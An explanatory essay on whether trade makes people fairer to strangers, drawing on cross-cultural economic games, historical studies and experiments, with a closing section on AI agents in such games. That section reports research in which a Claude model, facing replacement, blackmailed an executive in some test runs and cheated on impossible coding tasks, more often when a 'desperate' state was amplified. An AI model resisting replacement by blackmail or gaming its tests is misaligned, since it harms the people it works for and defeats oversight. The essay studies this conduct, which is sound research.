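Across the fifteen populations, the correlation between the share of calories bought and mean dictator offers was 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 1.0, so the link could be fairly modest or nearly perfect. Henrich and colleagues also used each community's market integration to predict what individuals offered, controlling for age, sex, schooling, income, wealth, household size, community size and religion. In the dictator game, people in a community that bought all its food were predicted to offer about 17 percentage points more than people in one that bought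 none, give or take 7. The difference was about 10 points in the ultimatum game and 11 in the third-party game.

Those are large differences between communities, but they are a poor guide to what any one person will offer. All the variables together accounted for about a tenth of the variation in individual dictator offers.

The Au, who buy 1% of their calories, gave almost as much as people in Accra. They had also stood out in the first round, when they made and rejected offers of more than half. In Au villages a gift puts the receiver in debt to the giver, who may call it in at an awkward moment, so people have good reason to refuse large gifts. The team added a second population from Papua New Guinea, the Sursurunga, to see whether the pattern would recur, and it did. Both populations weaken the overall correlation, which rises to 0.84 without the Au.

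Religion was separately associated with offers. People who professed Islam or Christianity offered about 6 points more in the dictator game and 10 more in the ultimatum game, but no more in the third-party game. The researchers treat this result as tentative because few players followed a local religion or none, and because the association disappears once they allow for differences between continents.

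Community size did not predict how much people gave, but it did predict how readily they punished. In a community of 50 people, the researchers' model predicts that most players would let even an offer of zero pass. In one of 5,000, the most common response would be to punish anything less than an equal split. Henrich and colleagues suggest that gossip is enough to keep a small village in order, while a town needs people who will pay to punish strangers. Market integration had no such effect. In the ultimatum game it even went with somewhat less punishment once the researchers took community size into account. (A known readiness to reject bad offers may also serve as a commitment, which a later section takes up.)

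### Does a trader's own trading matter?

If Ricard was right that a merchant's own dealings make him honest, people who trade a lot should treat strangers better than their neighbours who rarely trade do. The first study made this comparison and mostly found no difference.

After the researchers controlled for society, a proposer's age, sex, schooling, relative wealth and own involvement in the market did not predict the offer. In six societies, wage workers made much the same ultimatum offers as other people. The clear exception was the Orma, herders in Kenya, among whom wage workers offered more. Machiguenga farmers who used more land for cash crops also tended to offer more, but the evidence was weak, and there was no such relation among the Au and the neighbouring Gnau.

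The second round supports the same conclusion. In the supplement to the 2010 study, Henrich and colleagues took the communities where they had data on individual households and split each player's market integration into two parts, the community average and the household's difference from it. Only the community average predicted offers. In a village where few families bought most of their food, a family that did was apparently no fairer to strangers than its neighbors were.

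This is evidence against the most literal version of character formation, in which each trader improves by trading, but it doesn't refute it. Many of the groups were small, and two had only ten pairs of players. The food survey asked about a single day and then whether that day was typical, so the household figures were noisy, and such noise tends to hide a real effect. A merchant who has learned fair dealing might also pass it on to his neighbours, as Smith's remark about probity coming into fashion suggests. The whole village would then change together, and a comparison within the village would miss it.

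Individuals differed a great deal. In the first study, a proposer's society accounted for only about 12% of the variation in offers. The researchers' measures of trade did not explain the rest, some of which may have been chance or confusion about the rules.

### Norms that outlast the traders

Henrich explains the pattern by cultural evolution. He and his colleagues argue that for most of human history, dealing with outsiders was dangerous, and people relied on kinship, reciprocity and rank to decide whom to treat well. Some groups developed norms of fairness that also covered strangers. Their members could trade more widely and with fewer precautions, so the groups prospered. The norms then spread as other groups imitated the prosperous ones, were absorbed by them or lost wars to them. Sometimes leaders adopted the norms because they saw the advantage.

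Henrich and colleagues found that people in small communities without markets or world religions cared relatively little about fairness to strangers. This counts against the rival view in the 2010 paper, that people have an inborn psychology suited to small bands and are fair to strangers because they mistakenly treat them like kin or partners. If that were right, people who still live in small groups should be at least as fair as anyone else.

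In cultural evolution, children learn by copying the people around them, especially successful and respected ones. According to the first study, they eventually come to value norms such as "treat strangers equitably" as goals in themselves. American second graders are fairly selfish in these games, and fair offers develop slowly over the first two decades of life. In an essay on Evonomics, Henrich says that players reach adult levels only in their mid-twenties.

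This account combines two of the old mechanisms, selection and character formation. Selection acts on norms, because groups that deal fairly with strangers do better and others copy them. Individuals also come to care about fairness, but mainly by growing up among people who already do. A retired schoolteacher in Missouri may never have sold anything and still offer half, because she learned to do so from people whose grandparents learned it. She would have different values if she had grown up among the Hadza, but her own shopping need not have changed them.

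Fairness to strangers is also only part of good character. Henrich stresses that low offers in small societies can express loyalty to family and friends, who have a better claim on the money than an unknown player. Market norms require people to give up chances to help a friend when helping would mean cheating a stranger. Montesquieu noticed the same trade-off when he wrote that commerce favours exact justice over generosity.

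It's also unclear how general the learned fairness is. In the first study, some societies played a public goods game, in which each player puts some money into a common pot, and the researcher increases the pot and divides it equally. The Orma immediately called it "the harambee game", after the *harambee*, a local collection for projects such as schools. Richer Orma put in more, as they are supposed to at a real *harambee*, but they did not offer more in the ultimatum game. They seem to have matched each game to a familiar kind of situation and followed the rule for it. A player in Accra might likewise have a good rule for cash dealings with strangers without being any gentler in the rest of his life.

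### Did the players believe it was a one-off?

*Economic models are not evolutionary models* (2005), a commentary on the first study, questions whether people in small, cohesive groups believe that a game is really anonymous, since villagers may have known each other all their lives. If the players expected word to get out, they would make offers that protected their reputations, and the games would not test how they behave in a one-off exchange.

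Henrich and colleagues reply that if players had doubted their anonymity, those in the smallest communities should have been the most generous, because they had the most reason to suspect that others would find out. Instead, they were generally the least generous. This is a good reply, but it assumes that villagers would think better of someone for giving money to an unknown player. Where nobody expects such giving, a player who suspected that others would find out might still give little.

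A more direct check is to hide each player's choice from the researcher as well. Ensminger and Henrich report that players among the Orma and the Samburu, another herding people in Kenya, were just as generous under this double-blind procedure. The procedure made more difference in rural Missouri, though less than it usually does among American students, and the 2010 supplement mentions some effect among the Sanquianga of Colombia too. Compatriots ran the games in Missouri and Colombia, and Henrich and colleagues suspect that people care more about a compatriot's opinion than a foreign researcher's. Even so, some of the generosity in these two populations, which had the highest average dictator offers, apparently depended on who was watching.

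### Fifteen is a small number

Fifteen populations are few for a claim about humanity, and the team did not choose them at random, because it needed experienced fieldworkers who already knew a place well and were free to go. In the 2010 results, the link between market integration and ultimatum offers falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance if the Tsimane, among whom some games had gone slightly wrong, are excluded. The researchers can fairly reply that they repeated the main finding with mostly new populations and a better measure, and that it still holds in the dictator game.

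Lamba and Mace raised a different problem after running games in several villages of the Pahari Korwa, a people in India. They found that behaviour differed between villages and argued that what looks like culture may reflect local conditions, such as village size. They also said that Henrich's team had mostly sampled a single community in each place. In *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour* (2012), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that they had sampled more than one community at 11 of the 16 sites in the second round. In the ultimatum game, differences between sites accounted for 23.5% of the variation in offers, while differences between communities within a site accounted for only 3%.

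They add that norms can adapt to local conditions. A condition such as market access will then predict differences in behaviour between groups but not between individuals, because everyone in a group shares its norms. This fits the weak results for individual traders very well, but those results do little to test the theory, since a strong individual effect would not have refuted it either.

### What the calories measure

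The first-round rankings were rough. In the journal version, *Economic man in cross cultural perspective* (2005), the researchers swapped each pair of neighbouring ranks in turn and found that small ranking errors would not have changed the result.

Purchased calories are a more objective measure, but they show how much people depend on buying food, which is rather far from what Ricard had in mind. People can buy much of their food without trading much. The Dolgan and Nganasan of Siberia buy 63% of their calories, partly with state pensions, while Gusii farmers in Kenya grow crops for sale on such good land that they buy only 28%. The team also recorded how often players had bought goods to resell in the past month, as merchants do. This had almost no correlation with purchased calories (−0.1). The researchers reasonably dropped the measure because few players had resold anything, but that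 leaves the study with hardly any evidence about merchants.

The measure probably also reflects institutions that make markets possible, such as the rule of law, as Henrich and colleagues expect. People in Accra may deal fairly with strangers because they buy and sell, because they grew up with courts and police, or because they live in a city of two million. With fifteen populations, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

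### Which came first?

Fair people may be better at building markets. The first study states that there was "no way of knowing the direction of causality", and in Henrich's own theory it runs both ways. Norms of fairness make trade with strangers cheaper and safer, so markets grow where those norms exist, and growing markets then reward people for following them.

In his Evonomics essay, Henrich accepts that the correlation alone could mean that fair-minded people are drawn to markets. He points to later work designed to rule this out, including a study of Ethiopian herders who are tied to their land and live at different distances from a market. His own team had tried something similar in the first round, comparing five Tsimane villages in Bolivia at different distances along the river from San Borja, the only town where people could buy goods or find wage work. Offers differed between villages,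 but people in the villages closer to town were no more generous than the rest.

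## Does trade itself make people fairer, and by what route?

The Tsimane result counts against the idea that markets make people fairer, but only weakly, because it comes from five villages along one river. A better test would place markets at random, leave them for a century, and then compare people who live near one with people who don't. Something like this happened by accident in the highlands of southern Ethiopia.

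### Markets that began as army camps

Until the late nineteenth century the Arsi, an Oromo herding people, had no towns or trading centres. Then Menelik, who ruled Ethiopia until 1913, conquered them and built camps to hold their land. The soldiers brought their families, people began to trade with them, and the markets stayed after the camps lost their military purpose. Menelik picked the sites because they were easy to defend. Rustagi (2024) argues in *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules* that the prospects for trade had nothing to do with his choice. If so, the Arsi who ended up near a market were no more inclined to fairness beforehand than other Arsi.

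Rustagi compared people who belong to the same clan and use the same market but live at different distances from it, between one and five hours on foot. 720 people from 52 groups of households played a one-off, anonymous version of the public goods game that the Orma had called the *harambee* game. Each of two players received six birr, the Ethiopian currency, and chose how much to put into a common pot, which Rustagi increased by half and split equally. A player got back only 0.75 birr from each birr she put in, so a selfish player would put in nothing. If both put in everything, each would leave with nine birr.

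The players also decided how much they would contribute for every possible contribution by the other player. Rustagi used these answers to measure conditional cooperation, the willingness to contribute more when the other person does. The score is 0 for someone who always contributes nothing and 1 for someone whose contributions rise in step with the other player's. The average was 0.50, and the score fell by 0.18 with every additional 1.1 hours of walking to the market. People who lived farther away also spent about six fewer hours a month patrolling their group's commonly owned forest, against an average of 28.

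Cooperative families may have moved closer to the markets, but Rustagi thinks this was rare. The Arsi believe that living with one's ancestral group gives spiritual protection, and their settlements are older than the markets.

Rustagi found that people who went to market more often on the first market day, when mainly livestock is traded, were more cooperative. A buyer cannot easily tell whether a cow is healthy, and would struggle to find the seller again the next week, because the market in Dodola draws about 5,000 people and the sellers have no fixed places. Visits on the second day, when people sell boots, candles, honey and other things that are easier to inspect, made no difference. Living near other markets, which mostly sell goods that are easy to check, made no difference either, even though people close to them were also more prosperous.

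So trade seems to make people fairer when they have to rely on a stranger's honesty because they can't verify what they are getting. Buying and selling without that reliance may do little.

Sellers at the livestock markets are honest partly because the Oromo announce their clan when they meet, so a cheated buyer can punish the seller's clan. People near the markets also cooperated more in the anonymous game, where that threat was absent. But everyone in a group lives about equally far from the market, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a herder learns to cooperate from his own deals or from growing up among people who make such deals. The same problem arises with Henrich's villages.

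### Trade routes and folk tales

Three markets in one district may also be a special case. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke (2023) tried to cover most of the world by studying the folklore of 943 pre-industrial peoples. The anthropologist Yuri Berezkin had catalogued 2,564 motifs, each a short summary of a story, image or lesson, and recorded which peoples have them. Enke measured the importance of markets by how many of 30 words such as "trade", "money" and "profit" appear in a people's tales. He counted moral words in a similar way, for instance measuring universalism by comparing words like "justice" and "fairness" with words like "family", "homeland" and "obedience".

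Peoples whose tales contained more trade also had more morality in their tales. An increase of one standard deviation in the market measure was associated with an increase of 0.29 standard deviations for helpful behaviour, about 0.4 for trust and for universalism, and 0.44 for guilt, shame and anger. The pattern also held among peoples who lived less than 100 kilometres apart. Education, a possible proxy for modernization in general, was associated with less universalism.

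To test whether markets caused any of this, Enke used instrumental variables. This method requires a factor that affects how much a people trades but has no other connection with its morals, and uses only the differences in trade that the factor predicts. Enke chose two such factors. One was distance from ancient and early modern trade routes, which most peoples presumably did not consider when they settled. The other was ecological diversity, because people who live where different kinds of vegetation meet have more to exchange than people who all produce the same things.

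The estimates mostly went up. For universalism, the effect rose from 0.40 to 1.32 in the simplest version. Enke takes this as support, but a tripling calls for some caution. Some increase is expected, because folklore is a noisy measure of trade and noise makes the ordinary estimate too small. Part of the increase could also come from something else that spread along the trade routes. Religion is an obvious candidate, since Enke took his measure of the routes from a study of how trade spread Islam, and he reports that belief in a moralizing god goes with all four of his moral measures. But he got similar results from ecological diversity alone, and it's harder to see how religion would explain those.

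Counting words also has limits, as Enke acknowledges. A tale that mocks generosity counts the same as one that praises it. People might talk more about fairness and guilt because trade gives them more opportunities to be cheated. Tales are also evidence of what people thought worth telling their children, but not of how those children then behaved.

### Lost letters and private dice

For *Market integration accounts for local variation in generalized altruism* (2020), a team led by Baldassarri left 5,980 stamped and addressed letters on pavements and in other public places in 188 Italian communities, and counted how many arrived. People who picked up a letter gained nothing by posting it and didn't know that anyone was studying them. The study therefore avoids the doubt about whether the players in Henrich's games believed they were anonymous.

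People returned 38% of the letters in the north of Italy and 18% in the south. They returned more where the economy had grown faster during industrialization, where clusters of small specialized firms export their products, where more people were in the labour force, and where private jobs outnumbered public ones by more. These links became weaker but mostly survived when Baldassarri allowed for broad regional differences and for how many associations people belonged to. Letters to a "Mohamed Hassan" came back as often as letters to people with Italian names, 30.4% against 29.6%. (Letters to members of parliament came back 5.8% of the time.)

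Baldassarri says that her design does not support causal conclusions. Her measures of trade are also rather indirect, since an accountant in a private firm may deal with fewer strangers than a clerk at a public hospital.

*Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco, 2023) looks more closely at individual traders. It covers 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland, where some villagers take part in the market economy and others hardly do. Comparing people within the same village controls for everything the whole village shares, such as its size or its distance from a town.

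Each player rolled a die in private and reported the number, and higher numbers paid more. No one could tell whether an individual had lied, but honest reports of a fair six-sided die average 3.5, so a group that averages well above that must contain some liars. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022), the people in the market economy were honest and the others cheated. The others cheated less when a fellow villager would have borne the loss, but not when an outsider would have. Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco report that differences in childhood background, kinship, religion or wealth do not explain the result.

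This is better evidence that a person's own trading matters than Henrich's fieldwork, where a household's own purchases predicted nothing once the community average was known. But researchers did not assign these villagers to their occupations, so employers and customers may prefer honest people, or honest people may prefer that kind of work. To rule this out, researchers would have to observe the same people before and after they entered a market.

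### Families that moved

Posch and Raz (2025), in *Doux Commerce*, studied the United States between 1850 and 1920, when the railway network grew from about 9,000 miles to almost 240,000. They calculated how easily each county's residents could reach markets elsewhere. As a county's access improved, its people became more trusting, more tolerant and more cooperative with strangers, judging by censuses, newspapers, election returns, tax records and patents.

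An earlier version, Posch and Raz's *Markets Make Humans WEIRDer* (2024), follows individual families through the names parents gave their children. (WEIRD stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic, Henrich's label for the psychology of modern Western populations.) A name that is common in the local community but rare in the rest of the country suggests that the parents identify strongly with that community. Posch and Raz compared the names of siblings born before and after their family moved to another county.

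Families that moved to a county with better access to markets began to choose names that were less local than those chosen by families that moved to one with worse access. The difference appeared within a year and lasted for at least a decade, and the two groups' choices had not been diverging before they moved. The effect was concentrated among people who worked in commerce, transport or farming for distant markets. People in industries that served the local area, such as utilities or public administration, showed no change of this kind.

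In the 2025 version, Posch and Raz also checked for selection and found no systematic evidence that counties with improving access attracted migrants who were already more universalist. The migrants seem to have changed after they arrived, so this is the strongest evidence so far that commerce changes people as well as sorting them.

It is less certain what changed. A mother in a railway town may pick a name that is common nationwide because she calculates that it will help her son among strangers. The speed of the change fits that reading as well as it fits a change of values. Even the measures of cooperation come from a world in which people had reputations to protect, and none of these families faced a one-off test like the private die in Greenland.

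### Do markets use up the morals they need?

Posch and Raz also found that relatives supported each other less as market access grew. Critics of commerce had long predicted something like this. In Hirschman's account, Lord Bolingbroke and other opponents of the English government were already complaining in the 1730s that money was dissolving social bonds. Coleridge blamed the distress of 1817 on an "overbalance of the commercial spirit", and Marx and Engels made the destruction of family, love and patriotism part of their case against capitalism.

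These writers mostly thought that capitalism would triumph over whatever it dissolved. According to Hirschman's self-destruction thesis, the market also destroys the morals it needs. Fred Hirsch, whose 1976 book brought the thesis back to prominence, gave some reasons why these inherited morals would weaken over time.

Hirsch thought that a market economy needs officials who care about the general interest, because a central banker who set interest rates to enrich himself would do great damage. But a system based on self-interest can't produce such people, so it has to rely on those formed by older values. He also thought that truthfulness, trust and restraint depend largely on religious belief, which the calculating spirit of the market weakens. And as people get used to asking what they gain from everything, they become harder to persuade to contribute to shared goods.

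The economist Joseph Schumpeter had made a related argument in 1942. He thought capitalism encourages a critical attitude that first destroys the authority of kings and popes and then turns against private property.

Hirschman complained that Hirsch explained how the market affects values no more clearly than the eighteenth-century writers had. He also noticed that the two sides had almost never answered each other. He had little patience with the simplest version of the thesis, in which wealth makes people love luxury until they stop saving, because it repeats an old and discredited story about the fall of Rome.

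The fieldwork counts only partly against Hirsch. If markets simply wore away fairness, people in Accra and Missouri should be less fair to strangers than the Hadza, but they are fairer. Hirsch's claim, though, was that market societies use up their moral legacy over generations, and comparing Missouri with Tanzania at one moment can't show whether that legacy is shrinking, even if it is still large. The American evidence is more relevant because it covers seventy years, and cooperation with strangers rose where market access did. It's quite possible that trade makes people treat strangers better, as Montesquieu thought, and relatives worse, as the critics thought.

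### The price of a mouse

The most famous experimental evidence that markets erode morals is Falk and Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013). Participants could take money or save a mouse's life. The mice were real, left over from animal research, and would otherwise have been gassed. Before deciding, participants watched a video of mice dying this way.

*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) describes an experiment by Falk and Szech. When people decided on their own, 46% took 10 euros and let a mouse die. In the market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to divide 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed. In that version, 72% of the sellers accepted 10 euros or less. Falk and Szech concluded that market interaction lowers moral values.

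Bartling and colleagues noticed that the people who decided alone had done so once, while the market had run for ten rounds, so the difference might come from repetition. They ran an experiment with 404 active participants in Zurich that varied the market and the repetition separately. They replaced the mouse with a leprosy patient in India. Participants could share 20 Swiss francs between two people or forgo the money, in which case the experimenters gave a charity 60 francs, enough for one operation. In a separate group of 62 people, all but one thought that most others would call taking the money inappropriate.

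The table gives the share of participants willing to take 10 francs or less instead of the operation. For the ten-round versions, it uses the lowest amount a participant would accept in any round, as Falk and Szech did.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The decline from the top left (one round, no market) to the bottom right (ten rounds with a market) matches the mouse result almost exactly. But nearly all of it comes from repetition, since the market makes no difference in a single round and the difference it makes over ten rounds is small enough to be chance.

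Part of the difference between ten rounds and one arises because the count uses each person's worst round, and someone who decides ten times has ten chances to lapse. If each person's typical round is counted instead, the shares are 57.1% without a market and 56.6% with one, still higher than in a single round. The average hardly moved from the first round to the last, so participants did not become steadily worse. About 40% of those who decided without a market never changed their price, and they were just as moral as the people who decided once. To explain why the others wavered, Bartling and colleagues tentatively suggest that someone who gives up the money in one round may feel entitled to take it in another.

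So the mouse experiment doesn't show that markets erode morals, though the new one doesn't show that they are harmless. It lasted an hour and a half and could hardly detect the slow depletion Hirsch had in mind. Bartling and colleagues themselves point to contrary evidence in an earlier experiment, *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), in which sellers can offer a cheap product that harms a third party or a more expensive one that doesn't.

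Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2020) ran another experiment on harmful trades with a broad sample of the German population. Most people refused to trade, but many buyers and sellers made their decision depend on what others did. People in a market could therefore end up mostly trading or mostly refusing, depending on which they see others do.

### Habits carried over from repeated dealings

None of these studies shows how trading would change someone's character. Researchers have proposed several routes, each of which depends on a human trait that other kinds of agents might lack.

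Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue*, tested whether people carry habits from repeated dealings into one-off ones. Participants first played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and someone who defects against a cooperator gets 5. If a player's partner cooperates until someone defects and always defects after that, the player gains 2 at once by defecting but loses 2 in every later round. Cooperating with this partner therefore pays at least as well as defecting if the chance of another round is always at least one half.

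In Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment, some participants played under conditions that support cooperation and others under conditions that do not. Everyone then played one-off games, in which generosity could bring no later benefit. Health Canal's *Good Habits Can Instill 'Habits of Virtue'* (2015) reports that rules encouraging cooperation led people to respond more altruistically even in new contexts. Peysakhovich and Rand argue that people internalize whatever usually succeeds under the rules they live with, then keep doing it where those rules no longer apply.

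This could be how Ricard's merchant becomes honest. He gives full measure many times because his customers will return, and then gives it out of habit to a sailor who won't. This requires that experience changes him lastingly and that he doesn't work out each case afresh. If he did, he would see that he has no future business to gain from the sailor.

In Zurich, repetition had the opposite effect, but a partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can retaliate, and a leprosy patient in India cannot. Repeated dealings presumably teach the habits they reward, so a market in which cheating regularly pays should teach people to cheat. We also can't tell from a laboratory session how long a good habit would last among strangers who can safely be cheated.

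### Returning a kindness

*Mean markets or kind commerce?*, by Dufwenberg, Johansson-Stenman and colleagues, starts from reciprocity, the desire to be kind to people who seem kind and unkind to people who seem unkind. The researchers compared how people behaved after no interaction, after barter between two people, and after trade among several people in a market. Their results fit the theory broadly, though not completely.

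A trade usually leaves both sides better off. If a farmer sees the miller's part in it as a kindness, he may want to do the miller a good turn later, even when nothing obliges him to. But he might also think the miller only wanted his money, and see no kindness to repay. This route to fairness therefore depends on how people read each other's intentions, and on their wanting to repay kindness more than self-interest alone would lead them to. It most naturally produces goodwill towards people one has already traded with, and a further step would be needed to extend that goodwill to a stranger who has done nothing yet.

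### Guilt and shame

Guilt makes cheating unpleasant even when nobody finds out. Suppose a dealer could keep a shilling that a stranger has overpaid, but would feel as bad as if he had lost two. He'll return it, perhaps after cool calculation. A tendency to guilt therefore deters cheating just as well in a calculating person as in a hot-headed one, provided that breaking a norm hurts and the person can't simply decide to stop minding.

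Shame protects a departing stranger less reliably than guilt does, because it usually depends on the thought of being seen. It would keep a man honest in front of his neighbours, and perhaps in front of imagined ones. Enke found that trading peoples tell more tales involving moral emotions, but he counted words for guilt, shame and anger together, so his finding doesn't separate guilt from shame. He also can't tell whether people in those societies felt more guilt or only spoke of it more.

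### Being chosen as a partner

Traders who can choose their partners will look for honest ones, so people compete to be chosen. *Market Institutions and the Evolution of Culture*, an experiment published by the Mercatus Center, compares two markets. In one, every contract was enforced automatically, and people came to treat each other more or less alike. In the other, participants could break their agreements, and they learned to tell trustworthy partners from untrustworthy ones. Trust in people in general was the same in both markets.

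By itself, this competition rewards only a good record, which a careful cheat can have. It rewards good character only if others can see some of the character behind the record. They often can, to some degree, because people blush, hesitate and contradict themselves, and keeping up a pretence for years is tiring. If this makes honest people easier to trust, the easiest way to seem honest may be to become honest. This route works only if good character is partly visible, hard to fake and possible to acquire.

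It would also explain why Rustagi found an effect for livestock but not for candles. Buyers can inspect candles themselves, so they don't need to judge the seller's character.

### What parents teach

Parents who live by trade have reason to raise children whom strangers will want to deal with. Enke suggests that people who benefit from exchange may teach their children to be helpful, to treat outsiders by the same rules as insiders, and to feel the emotions that enforce these rules. Folk tales are one way to teach this. A child who hears them learns the rules long before she has anything to sell, so she may already care about honesty by the time she can work out whether it benefits her.

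This route depends on a long childhood, in which people adopt the values of those around them without first asking how they would benefit. It also depends on parents shaping a new generation, since the traders themselves may not change. A village could therefore become fairer over sixty years even if no adult in it became fairer.

But teaching can't be the whole explanation. The American migrants changed the names they gave their children within a year of moving, and childhood background did not account for the difference in Greenland. If those results reflect values at all, adults can still acquire those values, at least when their own work brings them into the market.

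## Are AI agents calculators whose values stay fixed?

Trade seems to make people fairer through things like habit, guilt and a long childhood. These would have little effect on an agent that only calculates and whose values never change. But pure calculation and fixed values are separate assumptions about AI agents. An agent might calculate perfectly and still have values that experience can change, or it might have fixed values and pursue them badly.

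### How language models treat strangers

Researchers can give a language model the same games that Henrich's team took to the Machiguenga and the Orma. They describe the rules in text, and the model replies with its choice. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models from four companies with and without explicit reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each version played each game 100 times, always as a one-off. In their four-player public goods game, a player got back only half of her own contribution.

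| Model | Share given away in dictator game | Cooperates in prisoner's dilemma | Contributes in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
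| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning versions were less generous in every game, although Claude's cooperation hardly fell. Li and Shirado also varied the number of steps GPT-4o took to work through the public goods game. It contributed 96% of the time when it answered at once, but only 33% after fifteen steps. The method may have biased this result slightly, because GPT-4o itself broke the decision into sub-problems, and in one trial the last was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

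Even the reasoning models gave away between 28% and 42% in the dictator game, roughly the range between the Hadza, who gave 26%, and people in Accra, who gave 42%. The model o1 gave nothing in 16% of its trials. The comparison with people is loose, though, because the models had no real money at stake, whereas a herder who gives away half a day's wage has to do without it.

Reasoning did not make the models better off as a group. When four copies of GPT-4o played ten rounds together, they earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for four copies of o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but only by benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions.

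### Newer models and the last round

These results suggest that models become more selfish as they reason more, but newer models don't fit that pattern. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play twenty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. GPT-4o cooperated in 43% of rounds and the reasoning model GPT-5.2 in 54%. Claude 3.5 and its reasoning successor, Claude 4.6, both cooperated in 57%. The generations differ in much besides reasoning, so this doesn't show that reasoning is harmless, but evidently it doesn't always make models more selfish.

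Cooperation rates are a poor test of whether a model calculates, since an agent that cares about its partner may calculate that it should cooperate. De Melo and colleagues used a better test, the harmony game, in which each player earns more by cooperating whatever the other does. A selfish calculator and a kind one would therefore both cooperate. The older models did so only about 60% of the time. Their explanations often mention matching the partner's last move, even though matching a defection lost them points. The reasoning models cooperated every time. Some of what looked like caution or spite in older models may therefore have been confusion, and the newer ones seem to be much better calculators.

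AI agents still behave very differently when good conduct no longer benefits them. In the prisoner's dilemma that de Melo and colleagues used, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 7 points instead of 5. The twentieth round is the last, so the partner can't retaliate. Against a partner who had been generous throughout, GPT-5.2 always defected in that round and Claude 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the partner had a bad reputation, Gemini 3 cooperated more when a picture of the partner's face showed a friendly pattern of expressions.

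Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found the same spread in a much larger set of tests, with 25 models and 38 games. The models differed little in how well they coordinated and competed, but in the prisoner's dilemma their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). In the tenth and last round, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, whereas people usually cooperate 10 to 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, like Ricard's merchant on the less flattering reading, who is honest only while his credit matters.

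Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of a game. Their predecessor cooperated 96% of the time in a one-off prisoner's dilemma with reasoning switched on, which makes the first explanation somewhat more likely. A third possibility is that models interpret the game differently. GPT-5.2 may approach it as a puzzle about scoring points, and Claude as a question about how to treat someone.

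### States that work like passions

A calculating agent, by definition, has no passion that overrides its choice. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have found something fairly close to a passion in one of its models. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026), they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text, over the stories about desperation, for example, and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a "desperate" vector, which they could look for in other situations or add to the model's activations while it worked.

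They then tried this in a test where Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex reads that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model used the affair for blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and adding the same amount of "calm" lowered it to zero. In a second test, on programming tasks with no honest solution, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the researchers increased the "desperate" vector from its lowest setting to its highest.

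Moderate anger increased blackmail, but strong anger made the model send news of the affair to the whole company, which threw away its only leverage, much as a king might empty his treasury to avenge a slight. The writers Hirschman studied would have recognized this effect. Some of these states also seem to restrain the model, as guilt restrains people. When the researchers reduced the model's nervousness, it blackmailed more often and expressed fewer moral reservations.

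The researchers induced these states artificially, so the percentages don't show how often such states change the model's behaviour in ordinary use. But the "desperate" vector also rose without intervention as the model failed one test after another, and fell once a cheat had worked. When the researchers added desperation, the model's reasoning sometimes still read as composed and methodical. A trading agent may therefore explain its offers calmly even when a state like desperation is influencing them.

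The contest between interest and passion therefore applies to AI agents to some extent, but it's unclear whether commerce would calm or agitate them. A run of failed deals before a deadline might well agitate an agent, as failed tests did. Steady business could not calm an agent in the way Hume had in mind, because it has no lasting mood to calm. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the states as local, meaning that they mostly follow what the model is writing at that moment. It also stresses that the findings don't show whether the model feels anything. The lasting calming came from training, which weakened high-intensity states such as enthusiasm and strengthened reflective or gloomy ones.

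### Norms that other people's trade produced

A model that has never sold anything may still give a stranger half the money. It presumably learned to do so partly from its training text, whose writers are not a fair sample of humanity. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023), which Henrich co-wrote, put the questions of the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT 1,000 times each and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

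The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people (a correlation of −0.70 across 49 countries). The resemblance was greater in countries with higher income per person (a correlation of 0.85). If Henrich is right that markets spread norms of fairness to strangers, a model could pick up those norms from the writing of people who live by them. Commerce would then have shaped the model's character before it made any trades, just as it shaped the schoolteacher in Missouri who has never sold anything.

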